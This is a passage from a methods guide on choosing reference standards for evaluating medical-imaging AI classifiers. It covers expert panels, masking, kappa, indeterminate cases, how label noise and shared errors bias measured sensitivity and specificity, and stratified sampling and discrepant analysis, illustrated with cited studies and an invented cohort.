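Using routine reports as the reference standard costs little, but someone has to interpret their wording. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* used signed CT reports to evaluate an AI that reads chest X-rays. It counted findings described as "possible" or "suspicious" as present, so the reference standard misses less disease but probably includes some false positives. The radiologists wrote their reports on a system that did not display the AI's output. Many hospitals do show radiologists the output, and a report by a radiologist who has seen it is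 not an independent check on the AI.

Diagnosis codes are even cheaper to obtain but usually less reliable. A doctor may enter a code for a suspected disease to justify a test, or leave out a condition unrelated to the visit.

### What the classifier's own image can show

A panel that re-reads the image the classifier analysed can judge only what that image shows. If a lesion leaves no trace on the image, the panel and the classifier will both miss it, and the evaluation will count the case as a true negative. Finding such lesions requires information from outside the image. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that hiding the classifier's output from the readers does not solve this problem.

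One study of dental software found a sensitivity of 92.3% against radiograph readers and another found 47.9% against cone-beam CT, but the studies differed in more than their reference standard. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis*, which reported the higher figure, covered 60 teeth on 20 radiographs from a Polish university, labelled by one expert and one trainee. Its figures imply that only 13 of the teeth were diseased, so the exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 64% to almost 100%.

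The lower figure comes from Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025), in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*. They studied 339 teeth, nearly all molars, in patients due to have root canal treatment in London. Two endodontists (root canal specialists) read the cone-beam scans without knowing the radiograph results.

Two other endodontists read the radiographs themselves. It is therefore possible to change the reference standard while keeping the teeth and the software the same. The published totals imply these counts:

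| Lesion reported on the radiograph by | Lesion on cone-beam CT | No lesion on cone-beam CT |
|---|---|---|
| Software and endodontists | 57 | 0 |
| Endodontists only | 22 | 5 |
| Software only | 1 | 10 |
| Neither | 41 | 203 |
| Total | 121 | 218 |

The software found 58 of 121 lesions (47.9%) when judged against cone-beam CT, and 57 of 84 (67.9%) when judged against the endodontists' reading of the radiographs. The 20-point difference comes mainly from the 41 lesions that both the software and the endodontists missed, which count as misses in the first calculation and as true negatives in the second.

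That leaves another 24 points between 67.9% and the Polish study's 92.3%. Differences in patients and readers may explain some of this gap, and chance may too, since 67.9% lies within the Polish study's interval.

An image-based standard is still appropriate for some questions. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) used CT to confirm abnormalities in 940 patients, but counted an abnormality only if readers judged it visible on the matching X-ray, and excluded nodules smaller than 6 mm. The paper cites an earlier study in which measured performance was lower when every abnormality on CT counted.

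Their rule is fair for measuring how well the software reads X-rays, but it would overstate how well a negative result rules out disease, because a patient whose abnormality is invisible on the X-ray still has it. The rule also depends on the readers' judgement of what is visible. Basar and colleagues had the readers decide by consensus, without independent readings, so they could not measure how consistent those judgements were.

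The image can also limit which diseases an evaluation covers. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* compared a classifier with an ophthalmologist who graded the same photographs. These photographs cannot reliably show macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The study therefore defined "referable" disease as moderate or worse retinopathy, so its sensitivity estimate excludes patients who need referral only for the swelling.

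Even a very good image may not be enough to identify the disease. A dark area at the tip of a tooth's root usually means apical periodontitis, but Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a series of 1,611 such lesions in which 5.6% had a different origin. In a series of 236 surgical biopsies, the share was 42.4%, though lesions treated surgically are not a representative sample. Labels from image readers can be used to evaluate a detector of dark areas, but establishing the cause of those areas may require a biopsy.

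### Setting up a panel

Published evaluations often rely on few graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 approved devices that analyse eye images. Of the 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy, 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more. The number was unspecified for the other 32%. The graders typically read the same image as the device.

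Three readers are a sensible minimum, because an odd number cannot tie on a yes-or-no question. The members of a three-person panel in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* thought that three was enough and that expertise mattered more than numbers. That is only their opinion, but Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) found in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most panels in the 81 studies they reviewed had two or three members.

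Each reader should record a decision alone before any discussion. Otherwise a senior or confident reader can sway the others, and the hospital cannot tell how often they would have disagreed.

Readers should not see the classifier's flag, its score or any outline it draws on the image. A reader who defers to the flag will make the classifier look more accurate than it is. For the same reason, the hospital should show readers flagged and unflagged cases in random order and withhold from them any report written by someone who had seen the classifier's output.

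Masking is a problem when the panel needs information from the test under evaluation. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a comparison of two bowel scans, explains the dilemma. Showing the panel the scans could exaggerate the scans' accuracy, but hiding them could lead to wrong diagnoses. A panel can diagnose each patient without the test result and then again with it, but the METRIC investigators considered this impractical on a large scale, and only two of the 81 studies reviewed by Bertens and colleagues did it. The dilemma is less serious for an image classifier, because the readers can see the image without seeing the classifier's output.

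### Majority vote or discussion

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when one reader spots a lesion that the others overlook. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happened. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, first alone and then in discussion until they agreed.

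After discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate disease or worse. Individually, they had each identified between 74% and 82% of these. By majority vote, 185 (88%) were graded moderate or worse, and 22 of the remaining 25 were graded as having no disease. Another 10 photographs were graded moderate or worse by majority vote but not after discussion.

Changing the standard had less effect on the classifiers' results. The area under the curve for an older model was 0.952 against the majority grades and 0.942 against the agreed ones. For the newest model it was 0.986 against both. The newest model's advantage was 0.034 using the majority grades and 0.044 using the agreed ones, a difference that could matter to someone deciding whether to install an update. The agreed grades could also be wrong, because the specialists reached them by discussing the same photographs.

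Discussion helps more with some findings than with others. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the panels agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no reliability.

| Finding | Two individuals | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
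|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are easy to overlook but easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, so counting a case as positive if any reader marked it worked as well as discussion. Oedema is a matter of degree, and the readers needed to discuss how much should count as positive. With airspace opacities, the readers mostly disagreed about what a visible patch represented. A majority vote was as consistent as discussion for these, but Duggan and colleagues suggest that such findings may need another kind of scan.

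The readers held the discussions online, in writing, without knowing one another's identities. This limits the influence of dominant members and means the group doesn't need to find a time when everyone is free. Two rounds resolved 88% of the disagreements.

Even when a panel reaches consensus, another panel may disagree. Two panels once discussed the same possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions. A hospital that divides its cases between panels should therefore give them some of the same cases, as *Eustachian tube dysfunction* did with 20 patients.

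A cheaper arrangement is to have two readers and a senior colleague who settles their disagreements, as in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*. The senior colleague never sees a case that both readers missed. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* partly addressed this problem by having a cardiologist check a random sample of the ECGs that a majority of its five readers had called negative. The cardiologist also settled the ECGs on which the readers had no majority.

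Some investigators save more time by treating the classifier as one of the readers. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the grade for some images became final without further review if the algorithm and a human grader agreed. If both made the same mistake, the algorithm's grade was therefore counted as correct.

### What agreement statistics leave out

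The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two readers give the same answer. It is misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose two readers each call 10 of 1,000 cases positive, but only five cases are called positive by both. They agree on 990 cases, or 99%, although each reader calls half of the other's positives negative.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

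kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who each call 1% of cases positive would agree on 98.02% by chance, so kappa here is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.49. Because chance agreement depends on how common positive calls are, kappa values from hospitals with different prevalences are not directly comparable. A hospital should also report how many cases had each pattern of votes, such as three to none or two to one.

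Readers can agree with a high kappa and still be wrong. In the London dental study, the software and the endodontists agreed on 89% of teeth (kappa 0.68), but both had missed a lesion in 41 of those teeth. A low kappa between first readings shows that a single reader would have been an unreliable standard, but the final labels may still be good, since discussion may correct many of the errors.

Many studies give too little information for readers to judge their labels. Alkhattab and Bokhary found that only 17 of 44 dental AI studies reported agreement statistics for their own labels. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, only 36% of the panel studies explained how the experts handled disagreements.

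### Keeping indeterminate cases

Investigators often drop cases that remain unsettled because the image is poor, the disease is borderline or the experts cannot agree. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, for example, discarded every eye that received three different grades from three graders.

Restricting an evaluation to patients with unanimous grades can remove most of those with worse than mild disease. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, had three specialists grade diabetic retinopathy in photographs from 335 patients on a five-point scale. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, only two had received the same grade from all three specialists, so the restriction would have removed the other 34. When the researchers reduced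 the scale to whether the patient needed a referral, the specialists agreed on 309 of the 335 patients, so it helps to ask readers only for distinctions that the decision requires.

The number of unusable cases also depends on the panel's rules. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, compared three ways of grading the same 129 eyes. A majority rule left 11% ungradable, while a single reader and two readers with an adjudicator each left 1.5%.

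The panel should therefore be able to record a case as "indeterminate", along with the reason and, if possible, how likely it thinks the condition is. The hospital can then calculate how much these cases could change the result. Suppose a panel reviews the whole invented cohort and cannot settle 200 flagged and 100 unflagged cases. Among the rest, it confirms that 700 flagged and 150 unflagged cases have the condition.

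| Treatment of indeterminate cases | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 700 / 850 | 82.4% |
| Count all as having the condition | 900 / 1,150 | 78.3% |
| Count only the flagged ones as having it | 900 / 1,050 | 85.7% |
| Count only the unflagged ones as having it | 700 / 950 | 73.7% |

The last two rows are the highest and lowest possible values. If the hospital would make the same decision at 74% as at 86%, it can leave the 300 cases unsettled. If not, those cases are the best candidates for a more expensive test.

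### Matching the standard to the decision

One classifier may need different reference standards for different decisions. To find out whether a software update has changed the classifier's behaviour, a hospital could run both versions on the same scans and compare their outputs with existing reports. To decide whether radiologists can stop double-checking unflagged head scans for bleeding, it needs a much better standard than those reports. The procedure below uses the second decision as its example.

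1. **Write down the decision and the result that would change it.** The hospital might stop double-checking only if the classifier detects at least 95% of bleeds that need treatment.
2. **Define the condition to fit the decision.** Here it is a bleed that needs treatment and was present at the time of the scan. A definition that included old, harmless traces of blood would answer a different question.
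3. **Ask whether the classifier's image can show the condition.** A masked panel can re-read the scans for visible bleeds. Bleeds too faint to see on the original scan require a later scan or follow-up, with a time limit short enough to exclude new bleeds. If neither is available, the hospital should report only agreement with expert readers.
4. **Choose the cheapest standard whose errors could not reverse the decision.** If routine reports miss about 5% of bleeds, they cannot establish whether the classifier misses more or less than 5%.
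5. **Apply that standard in the same way to flagged and unflagged cases.** If patients will refuse the test or doctors will order it mainly for flagged cases, a slightly less accurate standard that everyone can have may give a better estimate.
6. **Fix the rules before the review begins.** They should cover masking, disagreements, vague wording and indeterminate cases. A trial on a few dozen cases, which the hospital then leaves out of the estimate, will show where readers interpret the definition differently.

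## How label errors change measured sensitivity and specificity

A wrong label can make a correct output look like an error, or the reverse. These mistakes don't average out. In the invented cohort, labels that are right for 98.9% of cases can cut the classifier's measured sensitivity from 80% to 41%.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, calls sensitivity and specificity "apparent" when they are calculated against an imperfect standard. The FDA calls the same quantities positive and negative percent agreement.

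### When the errors are unrelated

Suppose a language model labels the whole invented cohort from the radiology reports, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that, among cases with the same true status, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the label's errors. The classifier would then flag 80% of the correctly labeled cases with the condition and 80% of the incorrectly labeled ones.

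Of the 1,000 cases with the condition, 900 are labeled positive and 100 negative. The classifier flags 720 of the 900 and 80 of the 100. Of the 99,000 cases without the condition, 990 are wrongly labeled positive and 98,010 are correctly labeled negative. The classifier flags 5% of each group, or about 50 and 4,900 cases.

| Classifier | Label | Cases | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
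| Flagged | Positive | 770 | 720 | 50 |
| Flagged | Negative | 4,980 | 80 | 4,900 |
| Unflagged | Positive | 1,120 | 180 | 940 |
| Unflagged | Negative | 93,130 | 20 | 93,110 |

The hospital sees only the first three columns, which give an apparent sensitivity of 770/1,890, or 40.7%, and an apparent specificity of 93,130/98,110, or 94.9%. The true values are 80% and 95%.

Measured sensitivity is too low because 1,120 unflagged cases have positive labels and count as misses, although 940 of them (84%) do not have the condition. A radiologist auditing these apparent misses would mostly find label errors. The measured PPV is 13.4%, close to the true value of 13.9%, because the 50 healthy flagged cases with positive labels partly offset the 80 sick flagged cases with negative labels.

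Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formulas. Here Se and Sp are the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeL and SpL are the label's:

apparent sensitivity = [prevalence × Se × SeL + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − SpL)] / [prevalence × SeL + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − SpL)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − prevalence) × Sp × SpL + prevalence × (1 − Se) × (1 − SeL)] / [(1 − prevalence) × SpL + prevalence × (1 − SeL)]

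Each denominator is the share of cases with that label, and each numerator is the share on which the classifier and the label agree. Rearranging the formulas shows where the error comes from:

apparent sensitivity = Se − (share of positive labels that are wrong) × (Se + Sp − 1)

apparent specificity = Sp − (share of negative labels that are wrong) × (Se + Sp − 1)

In the invented cohort, 990 of the 1,890 positive labels (52.4%) are wrong. Multiplying this percentage by 0.75 gives the 39-point loss in measured sensitivity. Only 100 of the 98,110 negative labels are wrong, so measured specificity falls by less than a tenth of a point.

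Any classifier that does better than chance has Se + Sp greater than 1. Under conditional independence, label errors can therefore only lower its apparent sensitivity and specificity, and the drop is largest for the best classifiers. A perfect classifier would have an apparent sensitivity of 47.6% in this cohort, because it would correctly not flag the 990 cases wrongly labelled positive.

McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, then reversed 5% of the labels at random. The test's measured sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.9%, and its specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%. A hospital that required a measured sensitivity of 95% would therefore reject the test because of the label errors. The paper warns that even small label errors can make a 99% performance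 requirement almost unachievable.

Noisy labels also distort comparisons between versions of a classifier. If an update raised the invented classifier's true sensitivity from 80% to 90%, its apparent sensitivity would rise only from 40.7% to 45.5%. Another update might detect no additional patients but triple the false alarms, reducing specificity to 85%. Its apparent sensitivity would be 46.0%, slightly higher than the first update's, because some of the extra false alarms would coincide with false-positive labels. The hospital could detect the problem from apparent specificity, so it needs to look at both measures.

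### Rare and common conditions

The same classifier and label give very different results at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Positive labels that are wrong | Apparent sensitivity | Negative labels that are wrong | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.4% | 40.7% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 76.8% | 2.5% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 79.2% | 9.2% | 88.1% |
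| 80% | 0.3% | 79.8% | 28.8% | 73.4% |

When a condition is rare, most patients are healthy, so even a small false-positive rate in the labels can produce more false positive labels than correct ones. When the condition is common, few patients are healthy, so the cases the label misses can make up a large share of those labeled negative. At 20% prevalence, the label misses 2,000 cases and produces only 800 false positives, so measured sensitivity is only about three points too low. A change in prevalence between two quarters can therefore look like a change in the classifier's accuracy.

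Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. At 10% prevalence, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity reduced a perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity to about 53%. (The abstract attributes the 53% to a label specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% at 95%.) At 90% prevalence, labels with perfect specificity and 90% sensitivity reduced the classifier's apparent specificity to about 53%.

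Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that favour specificity when the finding is rare. In the invented cohort, a cautious label with only 70% sensitivity but 99.9% specificity would give an apparent sensitivity of 70.7%, much closer to the true value than 40.7%. But this advice assumes conditional independence. A cautious prompt may drop findings the radiologist described as "possible", and these may also be the ones the classifier is most likely to miss.

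At the other extreme, most patients in a study of advanced cancer may have died. Walker, Slipski and Natanzon (2025), in *Behavior of test specificity under an imperfect gold standard*, simulated a perfect indicator of death and compared it with a gold standard that missed 1% to 10% of deaths but never recorded a living patient as dead. When 98% of patients had died and the gold standard missed 1% of the deaths, the perfect indicator's measured specificity was just under 67%.

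For example, if 9,800 of 10,000 patients have died and the gold standard misses 98 of those deaths, it lists 298 people as alive. The indicator correctly reports those 98 patients as dead, but each counts as a false positive, so its measured specificity is 200/298, or 67.1%. If only half of the patients had died, its measured specificity against the same gold standard would be 99.0%.

Walker and colleagues then tested a real death indicator from oncology datasets against the US National Death Index, which compiles death certificates. Researchers use the Index as a gold standard, although *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population* acknowledges that it is not perfectly complete. The results closely matched the simulation, which is good evidence that missing deaths can explain low measured specificity, although a real indicator may also make errors.

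### When the classifier and the label share errors

Conditional independence often fails, and shared errors can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose the label misses 100 of the 1,000 cases with the condition in the invented cohort and makes no other error. The apparent sensitivity depends on which 100 it misses:

| Cases that the label misses | Calculation | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
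| Only cases that the classifier flags | 700 / 900 | 77.8% |
| A random 100 | 720 / 900 | 80.0% |
| Only cases that the classifier also misses | 800 / 900 | 88.9% |

The label is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, the hospital would count only 100 of the classifier's 200 misses, because the label also records the other 100 patients as healthy.

Subtil and colleagues account for shared errors by adding a term to the formula:

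apparent sensitivity = value under independence + [prevalence × c₁ + (1 − prevalence) × c₀] / share of cases with a positive label

Here c₁ is a covariance, the share of cases with the condition that both the classifier and the label miss, minus the share that both would miss if their errors were independent. c₀ is the equivalent for false positives among cases without the condition. In the last row of the table, both miss 10% of the cases with the condition, but if their errors were independent, both would miss only 20% × 10%, or 2%. So c₁ is 0.08, which adds 8.9 points to the measured sensitivity. The same numerator, divided by the share of cases with a negative label, gives the correction for specificity.

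Shared false positives also raise apparent sensitivity. The original label wrongly marks 990 healthy cases as positive, and the classifier would flag about 50 of them if its errors were independent of the label's. If it flagged half of them, perhaps because the radiologist and the classifier both mistook calcium deposits for blood, apparent sensitivity would be 64.3%. If it flagged 792, apparent sensitivity would be exactly 80%, but only because two large errors cancelled out.

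Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how far such overlaps could shift an estimate by assuming the greatest and the least possible agreement between classifier and label. In the invented cohort, their method gives an apparent sensitivity between 37.0% and 94.7%, with the accuracy of both the classifier and the label unchanged. Apparent specificity would stay between 94.9% and 96.0%. A hospital that knows how accurate its label is, but not how the label's errors overlap with the classifier's, therefore knows little about the classifier's sensitivity.

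When the classifier and the label tend to make the same errors (positive dependence), estimated sensitivity and specificity can be too high or too low, depending on prevalence. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors*, considered a test and a reference standard that both had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. With moderate positive dependence, the test's sensitivity was underestimated at low prevalence and overestimated at high prevalence, and the reverse was true of specificity. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the formula gives an apparent sensitivity of 69% at 10% prevalence and 89% at 90%. Sensitivity is underestimated when the condition is rare because many positive labels are wrong, and the shared errors only partly offset this.

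McHugh and colleagues say that inflated performance is rare and that random noise in the test or the comparator tends to hide it. That may be reasonable for a laboratory test compared with a doctor's diagnosis, but it is less reassuring for a classifier trained on doctors' readings of images and then tested against more such readings.

The hospital cannot work out the overlap from its four counts, because shared misses are counted among the cases that both the classifier and the label call negative. Analysts have to make an assumption about it, and estimates can depend heavily on assumptions that the data cannot test. For example, *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) estimated how often an AI that detects cell nuclei would agree with a new, similarly qualified reader. Raw agreement with the five existing readers was about 55%, but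 the estimates for a new reader ranged from 41% to 65% under different assumptions about the readers, the missing annotations and the dependence between human and AI errors. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and they come from only five slides.

### Where shared errors come from

Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume independence when the test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms, as a blood test and a scan do. The assumption is less reasonable for a classifier and a radiologist who read the same image, because both will miss anything the image does not show.

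*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared chest X-rays with CT scans taken within two weeks. It classed 44.6% of the 3,573 abnormalities on CT as not apparent on the X-ray, a category that included some findings too small to matter. It also cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which one algorithm had a sensitivity of 69.6% against CT and 82.7% against a consensus reading of the X-rays.

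In the London dental study, the software and the endodontists both missed 41 lesions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 22.

Reading the same image does not always have this effect. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, an AI and an emergency physician separately read X-rays from 920 patients. Across eight types of finding, the AI missed 27% of those on CT and the physician missed 38%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 10.3% of the findings, and the observed figure was 10.0%. For nodules and masses, both missed 22.4%, slightly below the 24.7% expected from independent errors. The study included only one physician, so the result may not apply to other readers, but it is a good reason to measure the overlap in errors where possible instead of assuming it.

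Training is a second source of shared errors. If radiologists tend to overlook a certain kind of fracture, a classifier trained on their labels can learn to treat it as normal, and its misses will count as correct when the test labels come from the same source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, described this mechanism and looked for signs of it in a public collection of knee X-rays. A panel of one radiologist and two residents regraded 50 images for osteoarthritis, 25 labelled negative and 25 labelled positive. They judged five of the negatives to be positive and none of the positives to be negative.

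That pattern is consistent with a collection whose labels miss disease, but the evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant and the panel may have had a lower threshold for calling disease. Panel members often disagreed in their first readings (kappa 0.38 for positive against negative), and they graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. Baltay and colleagues describe the panel's grades as a competing standard, not a demonstrated improvement. The mechanism remains plausible, but the study mainly shows how hard it is to tell which labels are wrong.

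The classifier and the label can also make errors on the same cases because those cases are hard, even if the two have nothing else in common. Subtil and colleagues note that two tests may both detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. In the invented cohort, the classifier detects 95% of obvious positives and 65% of subtle ones. If a label with no false positives caught all of the obvious cases and 80% of the subtle ones, apparent sensitivity would be 81.7%, less than two points too high. The effect grows when the label misses more subtle cases. If it caught 95% of the obvious cases and only 45% of the subtle ones, apparent sensitivity would be 85.4%.

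The dependence can also be negative when two tests detect different groups of patients. A blood test might find early infections that do not yet show on a scan, while the scan finds late ones that the blood test misses. The classifier would then look less sensitive than it is.

Labels extracted from radiology reports probably contain some errors that are related to the classifier's errors and some that are not. If the radiologist overlooked a bleed, the classifier may also have missed it. But if the language model misreads "no evidence of bleeding", the mistake has little to do with how the scan looks, so it is more likely to be independent of the classifier's errors. A hospital that checks its labels should therefore record whether each mistake came from the radiologist or the language model.

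### Errors that differ between patient groups

Label errors often cluster in particular patient groups. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives the example of a less experienced radiologist at a centre that mainly serves one population. Diagnosis codes can vary in the same way. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* contrasts dementia codes based on specialist evaluations with codes that doctors at a rural health system enter under time pressure.

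Such differences can create an apparent gap in performance where none exists. Suppose the invented classifier is equally accurate in two groups with 1% prevalence, and the labels have 90% sensitivity in both. If the labels have 99.9% specificity in one group and 99% in the other, apparent sensitivity will be 72.6% in the first and 40.7% in the second. A gap can also appear when the labels are equally accurate in both groups but prevalence differs. If the labels have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity in both groups, apparent sensitivity will be 66.9% at 5% prevalence and 40.7% at 1% prevalence.

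Shared errors can hide a real gap. Suppose each of two groups contains 500 patients with the condition, and the labels' only error is to miss 125 patients in group B whom the classifier also misses:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 400 | 300 |
| Missed by both classifier and label | 0 | 125 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
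| Apparent sensitivity | 400/500 = 80% | 300/375 = 80% |

A classifier can acquire this kind of error during training. In an experiment described in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled a random 25% of the positive patients in one group as negative, then compared models trained on the altered data with models trained on clean data. When a patient's group was hard for the models to identify from the image, performance did not fall significantly, probably because the models learned the correct pattern from the other group. When the group was easy to identify, performance fell more in the underdiagnosed group.

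The researchers could detect this loss because they knew which labels they had changed. Petersen and colleagues point out that the loss would be undetectable if the test labels contained the same systematic errors. One of their examples is a commercial algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a proxy for patients' need for care. Racial groups differed in their access to care, and the algorithm's risk predictions were severely biased. Testing it against costs would not have revealed the bias, because patients who needed care but could not get it would have had low costs in the test data too.

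*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) states that even detecting label bias usually requires clean annotations, which are rarely available. For models that outline structures in images, it proposes looking for training labels that contradict the model's confident predictions. This can identify suspicious labels with little effort, but it is likely to miss errors that the model has learned. A hospital that suspects a hidden gap between groups needs to apply a better reference standard to a random sample from each group, including cases that are negative according to both the classifier and the label.

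## Combining a small gold-standard sample with many noisy labels

A label too inaccurate to serve as a reference standard can still show where a classifier's misses are likely to be. In the invented cohort, the language-model label is positive for only 1,120 of the 94,250 unflagged cases, but those 1,120 cases include 180 of the 200 misses. Experts reviewing them would find a miss in about one in six cases, compared with one in 471 across all unflagged cases.

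If a hospital has a noisy label for every case but can afford expert review for only some, it can use the labels to choose which cases the experts see, or it can correct for the label errors with a formula. The calculations below assume that the experts are always right. Unless otherwise stated, they also assume that the label has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and that its errors are independent of the classifier's.

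### Sampling from all four cells

The classifier's output and the label together divide the cohort into four cells. Investigators draw a random sample from each cell, experts determine the true status of the sampled cases, and the share with the condition is multiplied by the size of the cell. Then:

sensitivity = estimated positives in the two flagged cells / estimated positives in all four cells

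Specificity is the estimated number of negatives in the two unflagged cells divided by the estimated number of negatives in all four. The weighting is the same as in any planned sample, with the cells as strata.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the estimates and their standard errors for this design. In their hypothetical example, a new test has an apparent sensitivity of 90% against an imperfect comparator in 3,000 specimens. Applying a perfect test to 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results raises the estimate to 95.6%. By their calculation, comparing the new test directly with the perfect test would take about 1,450 specimens, rather than these 800, to reach the same precision.

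The design does not require conditional independence. The classifier and the label can tend to err on the same cases without biasing the estimated counts, because experts measure the share of true positives in each cell directly. A poor label does not bias the counts either, but it saves fewer expert reviews.

With 200 reviews per cell, a typical result for the invented cohort would be:

| Classifier | Label | Cases | Reviewed | Condition found | Estimated with condition |
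|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Positive | 770 | 200 | 187 | 720 |
| Flagged | Negative | 4,980 | 200 | 3 | 75 |
| Unflagged | Positive | 1,120 | 200 | 32 | 179 |
| Unflagged | Negative | 93,130 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated sensitivity is 795/974, or 81.6%, close to the true 80%. But the estimate is very uncertain because each reviewed case in the bottom row represents 466 cases. Reviewers found no positives among the 200 cases they checked there, and a single one would have cut the estimate to 55%. Even with none found, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1,400 missed cases in that cell, which would lower sensitivity to 34%.

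Hawkins and colleagues' example avoids this problem because about two-thirds of the specimens are positive and only 400 of the 3,000 are negative on both tests. When the condition is rare, nearly all cases are in the cell where both the classifier and the label are negative. In the invented cohort, this cell accounts for more than 90% of the variance of the sensitivity estimate.

An equal split is therefore a poor use of the experts' time. Neyman allocation would put about 69% of the reviews in the both-negative cell, 21% among the unflagged cases with positive labels, 8% among the flagged cases with negative labels and 2% in the both-positive cell. The next table shows how the lower limit on sensitivity rises with more reviews of the both-negative cell, if those reviews find no positives and the estimates for the other cells stay the same.

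| Both-negative cases reviewed | Most misses compatible with finding none | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,393 | 34% |
| 500 | 556 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 277 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 91 | 75% |

The hospital needs this limit most when the classifier and the label share errors. Suppose the classifier misses 200 positive patients, and the label's only errors are to miss 100 of them. The both-negative cell then contains 100 positives among 94,150 cases, and a sample of 200 would contain none of them about 81% of the time. In that case, the estimated sensitivity would be 800/900, or 88.9%, the same as if nobody had reviewed the cell. The estimated number of misses is still correct on average, because the occasional sample with a positive gives a figure that is far too high. But a hospital draws only one sample, so it should report the lower limit as well as the estimate.

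### Reviewing only the disagreements

Most expert reviews of cases that both the classifier and the noisy label mark as negative find no errors, so investigators may want to skip these cases. In discrepant analysis, experts adjudicate only the cases on which the classifier and the label disagree, and investigators assume that both are right whenever they agree.

The invented cohort has 6,100 disagreements. Adjudication finds the condition in 80 of the 4,980 flagged cases with negative labels and in 180 of the 1,120 unflagged cases with positive labels. Counting all 770 cases in the both-positive cell as true positives gives:

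sensitivity = (770 + 80) / (770 + 80 + 180) = 850 / 1,030 = 82.5%

The corresponding specificity is 95.0%. Both figures are close to the truth, and the sensitivity is much better than the 40.7% measured against the raw labels. This accuracy depends on the classifier and the label making errors independently, which leaves only 20 positives among the cases that both call negative. If the label instead misses 100 of the patients whom the classifier misses and makes no other error, experts would review 5,050 disagreements and find the label right every time. The estimated sensitivity would remain at 88.9%, because nobody would review the 100 patients whom both missed.

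Adjudication can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, so the revised figures can only stay the same or rise. The FDA points out that even settling each disagreement by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the invented cohort, it would raise measured sensitivity from 40.7% to about 85%.

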